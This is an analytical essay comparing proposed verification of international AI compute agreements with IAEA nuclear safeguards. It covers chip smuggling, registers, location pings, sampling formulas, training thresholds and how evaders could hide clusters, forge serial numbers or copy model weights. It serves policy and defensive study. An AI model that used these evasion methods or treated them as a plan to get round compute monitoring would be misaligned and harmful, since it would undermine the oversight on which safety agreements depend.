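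Horowitz and Kahn's case is strong against a cartel but weaker against monitoring. A cartel fails when an outsider learns to make the product, but an inspectorate can cope if the new producer has joined the agreement, because it can inspect the new factory too. The IAEA monitors plants in countries that enrich their own uranium, such as Japan and Brazil, and does not need to deny them the technology. Huawei's factories would mean more work for inspectors under an AI agreement that includes China, but the agreement could still work, whereas the objection holds in full for an agreement without China.

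### What the smuggling shows

The evidence of smuggling has become stronger since Horowitz and Kahn wrote. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

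Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. In the first, it added up the alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. In the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are close for such uncertain figures. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

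The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On 8 December prosecutors charged another defendant with conspiring to divert servers to China, including for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). These remain allegations, and the missing chips may not all have reached China.

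The suspicion about Megaspeed came from the same calculation that IAEA inspectors use. Subtracting its closing stock from its receipts left 50,000 chips unaccounted for. A gap that size is obvious to anyone who compares the two numbers, but nobody was doing so routinely.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. Each sale is a chance to divert it. American officials have relied on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional overseas checks to detect diversion. The smuggling therefore shows how much leaks out of a system that hardly tracks chips after sale, and is weaker evidence of how much would leak if they were tracked.

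Even so, some smuggling methods would also work against treaty inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabeled goods and companies that looked legitimate. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress that when smugglers learned an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. An inspector who only read labels would be fooled, so inspectors would have to query the chips electronically, and preferably arrive without warning. A government could also do much more than a smuggler to cheat, such as forging customs records.

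### Counting chips from the factory

The alternative is to register each chip when it is made. Baker sketches how an inspectorate could do this mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. States would declare their AI chips and the machines that make them, each with a unique identifier. They would also keep data-center-quality chips only at declared factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, except during time-limited transit between them. Having a large number of these chips anywhere else would be a violation in itself, whatever they were used for.

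At the factory, instruments on the production line would record output, and inspectors would compare it with raw material purchases and with shipments leaving through monitored exits. Video or location trackers could follow the shipments. At the data center, inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. When a chip reached the end of its life, someone would have to watch its destruction, because an owner could easily obtain secret chips by falsely reporting them destroyed. An owner could instead keep old chips in monitored storage until they were obsolete.

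The obvious way to evade monitoring is to build a secret factory, and the biggest advantage of tracking chips rather than uranium is that this would be harder to do. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, using centrifuges made in Iran. A leading-edge chip factory costs over $10 billion and needs bus-sized machines that only ASML sells, and ASML's sales records would show where each one went.

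Older lithography machines would be hard to track. China has many of them, and its largest chip manufacturer uses them to make Huawei's AI chips. They can run for decades, so an inspectorate would have to find the machines already in use as well as monitor new sales. Their owners would also have to agree to inspections. IAEA inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades under an agreement that also involves the United States, so Taiwan's absence from the United Nations need not prevent inspections at TSMC.

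### Checking where a chip is

Ping-based location verification may be the cheapest way to track a chip after it leaves the factory. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is in or near Malaysia. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

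Because an owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, a fast reply is good evidence that the chip, or at least its key, is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply at all, and inspectors would have to visit if a chip kept failing to reply. The method also locates a chip only roughly, without showing which building it is in or how many other chips it is connected to. It can therefore support a register of chips but cannot enforce the cluster rule by itself.

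CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks qualified. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, Tavenner reports. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also favors timing signals and thinks a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. Both studies are about export controls, where the main opponent is a smuggler. A state with a good laboratory would have a better chance than a smuggler of extracting the chip's private key and answering from somewhere else.

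Chip-tracking technology is partly available in products. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia has not said whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill described below, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could build the required safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

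The Chip Security Act would require chip companies to help detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the first Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills likely to join the defense bill that Congress passes every year. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The final text was not yet public, and the bill was not yet law.

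The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism," such as pings or periodic on-site audits, for chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits let a company prepare for the visit, whereas nuclear inspectors often come at short notice. The copied serial numbers suggest that this is a serious weakness. The bill's scope matters more for a treaty, because it covers only chips going to or moving within foreign countries and would not register the very large number in American data centers.

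### The chips already sold

Even a perfect system for tracking new chips would start with an incomplete list. The IAEA has the same difficulty whenever a state with an existing nuclear program joins. Inspectors can measure the material the state shows them, but they have to reconstruct years of production to find out whether it has shown them everything.

The best-known failure is North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA analyzed samples from the plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Verification succeeded in South Africa, but slowly. The country had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991,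 and inspectors spent about two years comparing its declaration with its enrichment plant's operating records before they were satisfied.

Honest states also have trouble accounting for their plutonium. When the United States published a history of its plutonium in 1996, the recorded and measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities. Measurement errors, old estimates and poor early records can produce a gap that large without any theft.

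A first inventory of chips would be easier in one respect, because chips are whole items with identifiers, and Nvidia and TSMC have records of what they made and sold. Outsiders know much less. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end, and many clusters could go uncounted within that range. The companies' records would narrow it a great deal, but they cover sales only to the first buyer. After that, inspectors would have to follow each chip through distributors and resellers, some of which no longer exist or have reasons to lie.

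Chips also carry less evidence of their past. The North Korean samples were revealing because plutonium slowly decays into other elements, and the proportions show when someone separated it. A chip contains no similar record of which countries it has been in. Location software could help track old chips, but owners who are hiding chips will not install it.

Chips missing from a register matter less over time, but undeclared plutonium remains a threat. Plutonium-239, the main bomb material, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so whatever North Korea left out of its 1992 declaration is as dangerous now as it was then. AI chips generally last several years, although their exact lifetime is disputed, and newer ones soon outnumber them. If total capacity continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, an inspectorate that registered every new chip but no older ones would be missing about 30% of the world's capacity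 after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, a small share of a large stock can still be a lot of chips. The 21.3 million H100-equivalents of 2025 would still exist, and 1% of them would be enough for two clusters at the example threshold, or more if developers find ways to do the same work with less compute. Second, old chips become a smaller share of the total only while new ones are being made. If governments agreed to stop or slow chip production, the unregistered chips would stay a large share for as long as they worked. A register should therefore start before a pause, while production is still growing.

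### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Once a register exists, inspectors do not have to examine every chip on it. Baker gives a formula, adapted from Yonadav Shavit, for the number of random checks they need. Suppose the register lists N chips, and a cheat has removed M of them. One random check finds a missing chip with probability M/N, and fails to find one with probability 1 − M/N. If the checks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − M/N)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired chance of detection, gives:

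checks needed = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

A 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips are missing from 10 million requires about 2,300 checks (−2.303 / −0.0010005, with M/N at 0.001). Baker used a deliberately high figure of 2.5 billion chips to allow for growth, which raises the number of checks to about 576,000.

| Chips on the register | Missing chips | Checks for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
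| 10 million | 100,000 | 230 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 100,000 | 58,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | 576,000 |

If the missing chips are a small part of the total, the number of checks needed is close to 2.3 × N/M, where N is the total number of chips and M is the number missing. IAEA inspectors use the same arithmetic to find a problem in a store of 1,000 containers by opening 45. A large stock of chips therefore requires many checks only when a small number of missing chips is enough for a violation.

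Baker's figures are for a violation that takes a full year, so one round of checks a year is enough. But 10,000 chips are enough to break the training rule in a month. To have a 90% chance of noticing that they are missing within each month, inspectors would need twelve rounds a year, or about 27,600 checks. That is similar to the number of seals the IAEA verifies.

Independence is a demanding assumption because it requires each check to be a fresh random draw from the whole register. (Baker also lets the same chip be drawn twice, which slightly overstates the number of checks needed.) Inspectors would be tempted to save travel by checking many chips at each site. Suppose there are 500 data centers with 20,000 chips each, and a cheat has taken all 10,000 missing chips from one of them. If inspectors check 100 chips at each of 23 sites, they complete the required 2,300 checks but have less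 than a 5% chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. Random draws would average four or five chips per site and require visits to almost all 500. Monthly rounds would then mean about 6,000 visits a year, twice as many as the IAEA makes, unless some of the checks could be done remotely.

The formula also assumes that every check gives the right answer. If copied labels fooled inspectors half the time, inspectors would need twice as many checks. If clerical errors made one record in a thousand wrong, two or three chips would appear to be missing in every 2,300 checks even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would expect the same number if 10,000 chips were missing, so the register has to be accurate enough for them to explain nearly every discrepancy. Sampling the register also can't detect chips that were never recorded in it.

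### Would it cost more than nuclear inspections?

Baker concludes from three comparisons that inspections would cost about as much as the IAEA's, or less. "About as much" here includes any cost less than ten times the IAEA's.

Inspecting every large data center and the leading chip manufacturers' modern factories once a year would take fewer visits than the IAEA's total of about 3,000 inspections a year, though monthly visits might exceed it. When Baker wrote, estimates put the number of large data centers at 100 to 1,000, not all of which had advanced AI chips, and the leading chip manufacturers each reported fewer than 20 modern factories.

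The second is the number of items examined. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 165,000 items a year, including seals, most of them during annual stocktaking. With 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors would have to check 58,000 a year if a violation takes 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it takes 10,000. The higher figure is about three and a half times the IAEA's. With today's number of chips, inspectors would have far fewer items to check than the IAEA does.

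Baker's last comparison is of lost production. Baker calculates that safeguards cost about 0.002% of the world's economic output if they close the average nuclear plant for two days a year. For chips, Baker assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Checking 2.3 of every 10,000 chips would therefore idle about 0.006% of the world's AI capacity, whatever its size. Baker treats this as 0.006% of world output, as if AI chips produced everything in the economy, so the real cost would be much lower.

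Baker calls these calculations extremely rough, and they leave out some large costs. Developing secure identifiers and building them into every chip would cost money before the first inspection, and checking a chip for tampering may take much longer than checking a seal. The estimate of lost production also assumes that inspectors can verify a chip factory's output without interrupting it, for instance by monitoring what goes into and out of the machines. Baker warns that the cost could be much higher if inspectors had to stop the production line.

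## How much compute is too much, and how soon must misuse be found?

The number of chips inspectors have to check depends on how many missing chips would be enough for a violation, and the time between checks depends on how long the violation would take. For nuclear material, the IAEA has fixed numbers for both, which follow roughly from the physics of a bomb. An AI agreement could set a threshold in operations, but it would soon be out of date because developers need fewer operations every year to reach the same ability. Inspectors would also have to find a forbidden training run before it ended, because the trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

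### How the IAEA sets its targets

The IAEA's quantity target is the significant quantity, which its current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) still sets at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These values allow for the material a bomb maker would lose in processing.

Only a few of the 60 fuel assemblies described earlier are needed to hold this much material. About 1.7 tonnes of fresh fuel uranium, or roughly four assemblies, contains 75 kg of uranium-235 at 4.5% enrichment. A spent assembly contains about 5 kg of plutonium, so two are enough.

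The IAEA bases its time target for detecting misuse on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built the rest of the weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
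| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA defined the detection goals in the 2001 edition of its glossary as target times for discovering that a state has removed a significant quantity all at once or nearly so. The 2022 edition has no entry for them, though it still links inspection frequency to "timeliness detection goals." *Exclusion and Verification of Remote Nuclear Reactors* (2022), a physics paper on detecting hidden reactors, uses the same three periods. The IAEA can set longer goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

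It does not always meet these goals. In 2000 it fully met them at 85% of facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and partly met them at another 7%, according to the Washington research institute FDD (2017).

### Are the quantities too high?

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. The argument relies on estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which suggest that a highly capable bomb maker could get a 1-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium. One with little technical capability who wanted 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb, would need 6 kg. The IAEA's 8 kg, which includes processing losses, therefore seems reasonable for a country's first bomb but much too high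 for an expert who would settle for a small one.

Cochran also objected to the one-month goal, which is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert metal into bomb parts. That time is realistic, since by Cochran's estimate Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month is also too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before anyone put pressure on the state.

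The targets are therefore partly conventions. An advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. But any error in the quantities hardly changes over time, because the 2022 values are the same ones that Cochran criticized in 2005 and the explosive power of a kilogram of plutonium has not changed. The rate of production is also stable, at about a quarter of a gram of plutonium per megawatt of reactor heat per day. A large power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat therefore makes a significant quantity about every 11 days.

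### Limits on operations in law and in treaty drafts

The best-known legal threshold for AI is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both rules relied on companies to report their own figures, with no independent way to check them.

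A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty with two thresholds:

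- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations:** training is forbidden.
- **From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations:** training needs approval and monitoring.

Smaller runs would be free of both. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

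The upper threshold is low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the draft would forbid training another model with that much compute. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose low thresholds because setting them too high could be disastrous.

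An operation threshold is a legal limit, whereas a significant quantity sets how large a loss of nuclear material inspectors must be able to notice. A state can legally own thousands of significant quantities of plutonium. If the IAEA sets its figure too high, inspectors may overlook a small theft, while an operation threshold that is too high lets developers openly train a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

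Measurement alone cannot fully settle how much compute is too much or how soon misuse must be found. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

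### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so a model of a given ability takes less compute than it used to. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score, and then related the score to training compute:

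ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with more compute, and b measures how good the algorithms and data are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way, which was possible for three generations of Meta's Llama models. On average, k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match last year's ability with about a sixth of the compute, because e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> is about 6.

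The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three generations separately give 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the generation that gives 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.7-fold a year.

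Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post notes that the very largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

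At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, one chip does about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. That is already well below the cluster rule's example threshold of 100,000. If the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold in two years. The run would then need about 900 chips, which would fit in 28 of the racks described earlier.

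| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2.7-fold | 32,000 | 12,000 | 4,400 |
| 6-fold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| 20-fold | 32,000 | 1,600 | 80 |

This is like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb falling from 8 kg to about 220 g in two years. Inspectors checking chips at random need about 720 checks to have a 90% chance of detecting that 32,000 of 10 million registered chips are missing. They need about 25,600 checks if only 900 are missing.

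backslashN concludes that this is very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, if they aren't already. The worry is justified, but there are two reasons why a small secret project might not get the full benefit of better algorithms. First, it would have to know about the improvements, and companies keep many of them secret. Second, some improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis in which nearly all of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Only about 2.6-fold was independent of it. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this properly.

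MIRI's draft treaty would also forbid research on better training algorithms, which inspectors would look for through interviews and whistleblowers. If that worked, the thresholds would stay valid for much longer. But the ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a few people can do this research with a whiteboard and a modest number of computers.

### Later training and heavier use

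A threshold is also less effective if it counts only part of the training. Developers used to use nearly all their training compute for pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict text. They now also use a great deal for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model's answers are scored and the scores are used to train it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not show the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower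 loss than any of them but scores only 137. On a separate scale by Ho and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's average pace.

A limit on pretraining compute, like a limit on loss, would miss reinforcement learning. It could even do harm. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pretraining, and a limit on pretraining compute could have the same effect.

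The obvious remedy is to count all training, as MIRI's draft does. The count also has to include the operations used to train the starting weights. Otherwise, a developer could download a model that took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, add 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> more, and report a run below the limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which transfers some of the ability with a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so a monitor may have trouble telling it from ordinary inference.

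Heavier use of a finished model is a bigger gap, because it involves no training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer or makes many attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute for training reduces the compute needed for inference by a factor of ten. If this also holds in reverse, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute it wanted could compensate by using three to ten times as much compute on each answer.

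That would ruin a company with a billion users, but a secret government project that wants a few hundred very good answers could easily afford it. Heavy inference needs chips too, so the cluster rule limits it even though the training rule doesn't. This is a good reason for an agreement to limit unmonitored clusters as well as training runs.

### Is there an AI equivalent of the first bomb?

The significant quantity makes sense because a state's first bomb changes its position so much. Horowitz and Kahn argue in their AI Frontiers essay that a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and that even one old, crude weapon has enormous consequences for international politics. They think the value of AI instead rises gradually with its performance, as the value of engines and electricity did. If they are right, any threshold on the number of operations is arbitrary, and a state that trains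 slightly above it gains only slightly more than one that stays just below.

Their one concession is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so bring back the step, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. MIRI wrote its draft because it takes this possibility very seriously. It describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce far better systems within months or a few years. The side that starts the loop first could then gain a decisive lead, even if it was only slightly ahead.

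The disagreement affects how good monitoring has to be. If value rises gradually, the other side loses perhaps a few months' lead when one violation is missed. Companies already operate with gaps of that size: in late 2025, the top ten models on the scale of Ho and colleagues were within about four months of each other. If value instead jumps at some threshold, the other side could lose everything because of one missed violation, and a 90% chance of detection looks poor.

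A step would also make an agreement harder to get. Daley thinks states are most likely to accept monitoring when neither expects a small lead to last, because each then gains more from knowing what the other is doing than it loses by being watched. A state that thinks it is about to win a permanent advantage has little reason to be watched, so it would probably refuse monitoring even though its rival would welcome it.

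Neither side of this argument knows at how many operations a step would occur. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research has grown since Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025, which makes a step more plausible, but no experiment has located one. The designers of the first bombs could calculate roughly how much material they needed before they had it, but an AI threshold has to be a guess with a safety margin, and that margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

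### How much warning would inspectors get?

A forbidden training run is in one way easier for inspectors to detect than a theft of plutonium, because it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Daley notes that a large run can leave evidence before the model is finished. The length of the run is therefore the closest equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time, and inspectors have to find the run before it ends.

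But a developer can shorten a run by using more chips, whereas a bomb maker cannot shorten the conversion time much. The 90-day run on 32,000 chips would take nine days on 320,000, if they worked together as efficiently. The shortest possible warning thus depends on both rules at once:

shortest run = forbidden number of operations ÷ useful operations per second of the largest cluster that can escape monitoring

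| Forbidden run (operations) | Largest unmonitored cluster | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 100,000 chips | 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 chips | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 chips | 29 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 chips | 5 years |

Regulatory proposals often cite thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster, but the two work poorly together. A cluster just small enough to stay undeclared could exceed the training threshold in three days, so monthly inspections would almost certainly be too late. A limit of 10,000 chips would give inspectors about as much time to detect misuse as the IAEA's strictest goal allows. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would give them years, but would also put a great many small owners under monitoring.

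These times would be shorter if several hidden clusters could share a training run over the internet, and they shrink as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, 16 chips that would need five years to reach it today would need about 50 days if they started two years from now.

Discovering a training run after it has ended is much less useful than discovering a theft of plutonium late. Daley writes that discovery after the run "provides information, not a warning." If inspectors learn a year late that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, they know how much is gone and that it can be in only one bomb or hiding place at a time. If they recover it, the violation is over. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, however, fit on a portable drive. Inspectors who find that drive still cannot know how many copies exist, and a state that deletes one copy in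 front of them has not shown that it deleted the others.

Even if a run is stopped halfway, the state could take the latest saved copy of the weights to another site and continue training there. Inspectors would have to secure the saved copies as well as the chips.

Copying also makes a violation possible without any forbidden training. Someone can copy the weights of a lawfully trained model to an undeclared site, and every inventory will remain correct because the original is still in place. A stolen fuel assembly, by contrast, would be missing from the pool at the next count.

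Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, however. Hardware controls therefore keep some value after a theft, because they limit how many copies can run at once, but they cannot reduce that number to zero. Even MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips, sixteen H100s, would allow one copy of a very large model to run slowly, since those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each.

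Inspectors must find misuse early enough for governments to respond. If they discover a 90-day run on day 30, governments have 60 days to establish the facts, agree on them and act. Cochran thought a month was too short for this in the nuclear case. Daley recommends that chips report on a run while it is under way. Daley also recommends that the parties agree in advance on a fast procedure for challenges and a series of penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Agreeing on the penalties in advance would probably save more time than better sensors would.

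### Updating the thresholds

The usual answer to outdated thresholds is to revise them. Both the AI Act and MIRI's draft allow this, though the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. Under MIRI's draft, an executive council that begins with only the United States and China would run the agreement, partly so that it could change the terms quickly.

The first difficulty is that people want to move the thresholds in opposite directions. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models has to raise the threshold as runs get bigger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically. But by Kaplan's figures, that threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026.

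A treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower its threshold instead. If the threshold had to fall six-fold each year, MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would drop to 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over two and a half years. Each reduction would put more universities and small companies under the rules, and eventually the treaty would forbid runs that anybody could do on a few ordinary servers.

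People would also dispute how far to lower the threshold. Yearly gains could be anywhere from 1 to 50-fold, so the right correction after two years could be anywhere from none to 2,500-fold. The ability score of Ho and colleagues could help show when to revise the threshold. In simulations, it revealed a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed, so it can justify a closer look but not an automatic cut. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track several measures together: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what an agreement is meant to address than a count of operations is, but nobody can take them until the model exists. It is probably sensible to use tests of finished models to set the threshold, and operations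 to decide which runs inspectors watch.

Another option is to limit the share of compute that goes to research on making AI more capable, instead of the size of each run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their chip-hours by purpose, and gives an example in which a company cuts the share for such research from 66% to 20%. This avoids having to guess which run is dangerous, but this limit needs regular revision too. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's has been doing, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one.

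The IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged through decades of criticism, so its record gives little reason to expect frequent revision. This has done limited damage because the physics has not changed either. If an AI agreement took as long to revise its numbers, it would be regulating models that no longer mattered, so the parties would have to agree on a procedure and schedule for revision before signing.

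## Can computation be balanced like a stock of material?

Inspectors can account for AI chips more exactly than plutonium because chips can be counted individually. The use of the chips is harder to account for because computing leaves nothing behind to measure. Inspectors can add up the uses they have verified and judge whether the remaining computing capacity is too small for a violation. Both kinds of accounts leave a margin of uncertainty that could conceal a violation.

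### Why an honest plant's books don't balance

A plant's material unaccounted for is its opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. A store that opens the year with 200 sealed fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships 40 should close it with 220. If inspectors count 219, the IAEA has to find out whether a clerk made a mistake or an assembly is missing.

Measurement error makes powders and liquids harder to balance. Suppose a plant's tanks are empty at the start, it receives 100 kg and ships 99 kg, and it finds 0.4 kg at the end. The missing 0.6 kg means little if the measurements are accurate only to about 1 kg. An honest plant could just as easily record an apparent gain of 0.6 kg.

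Material also gets stuck, decays or goes out with the waste. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) describes a Japanese fuel factory where plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. An instrument could measure the powder in place, but its error of about 15% came to 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The operator at first refused to cut the gloveboxes open, but eventually spent $100 million cleaning and replacing them. In 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

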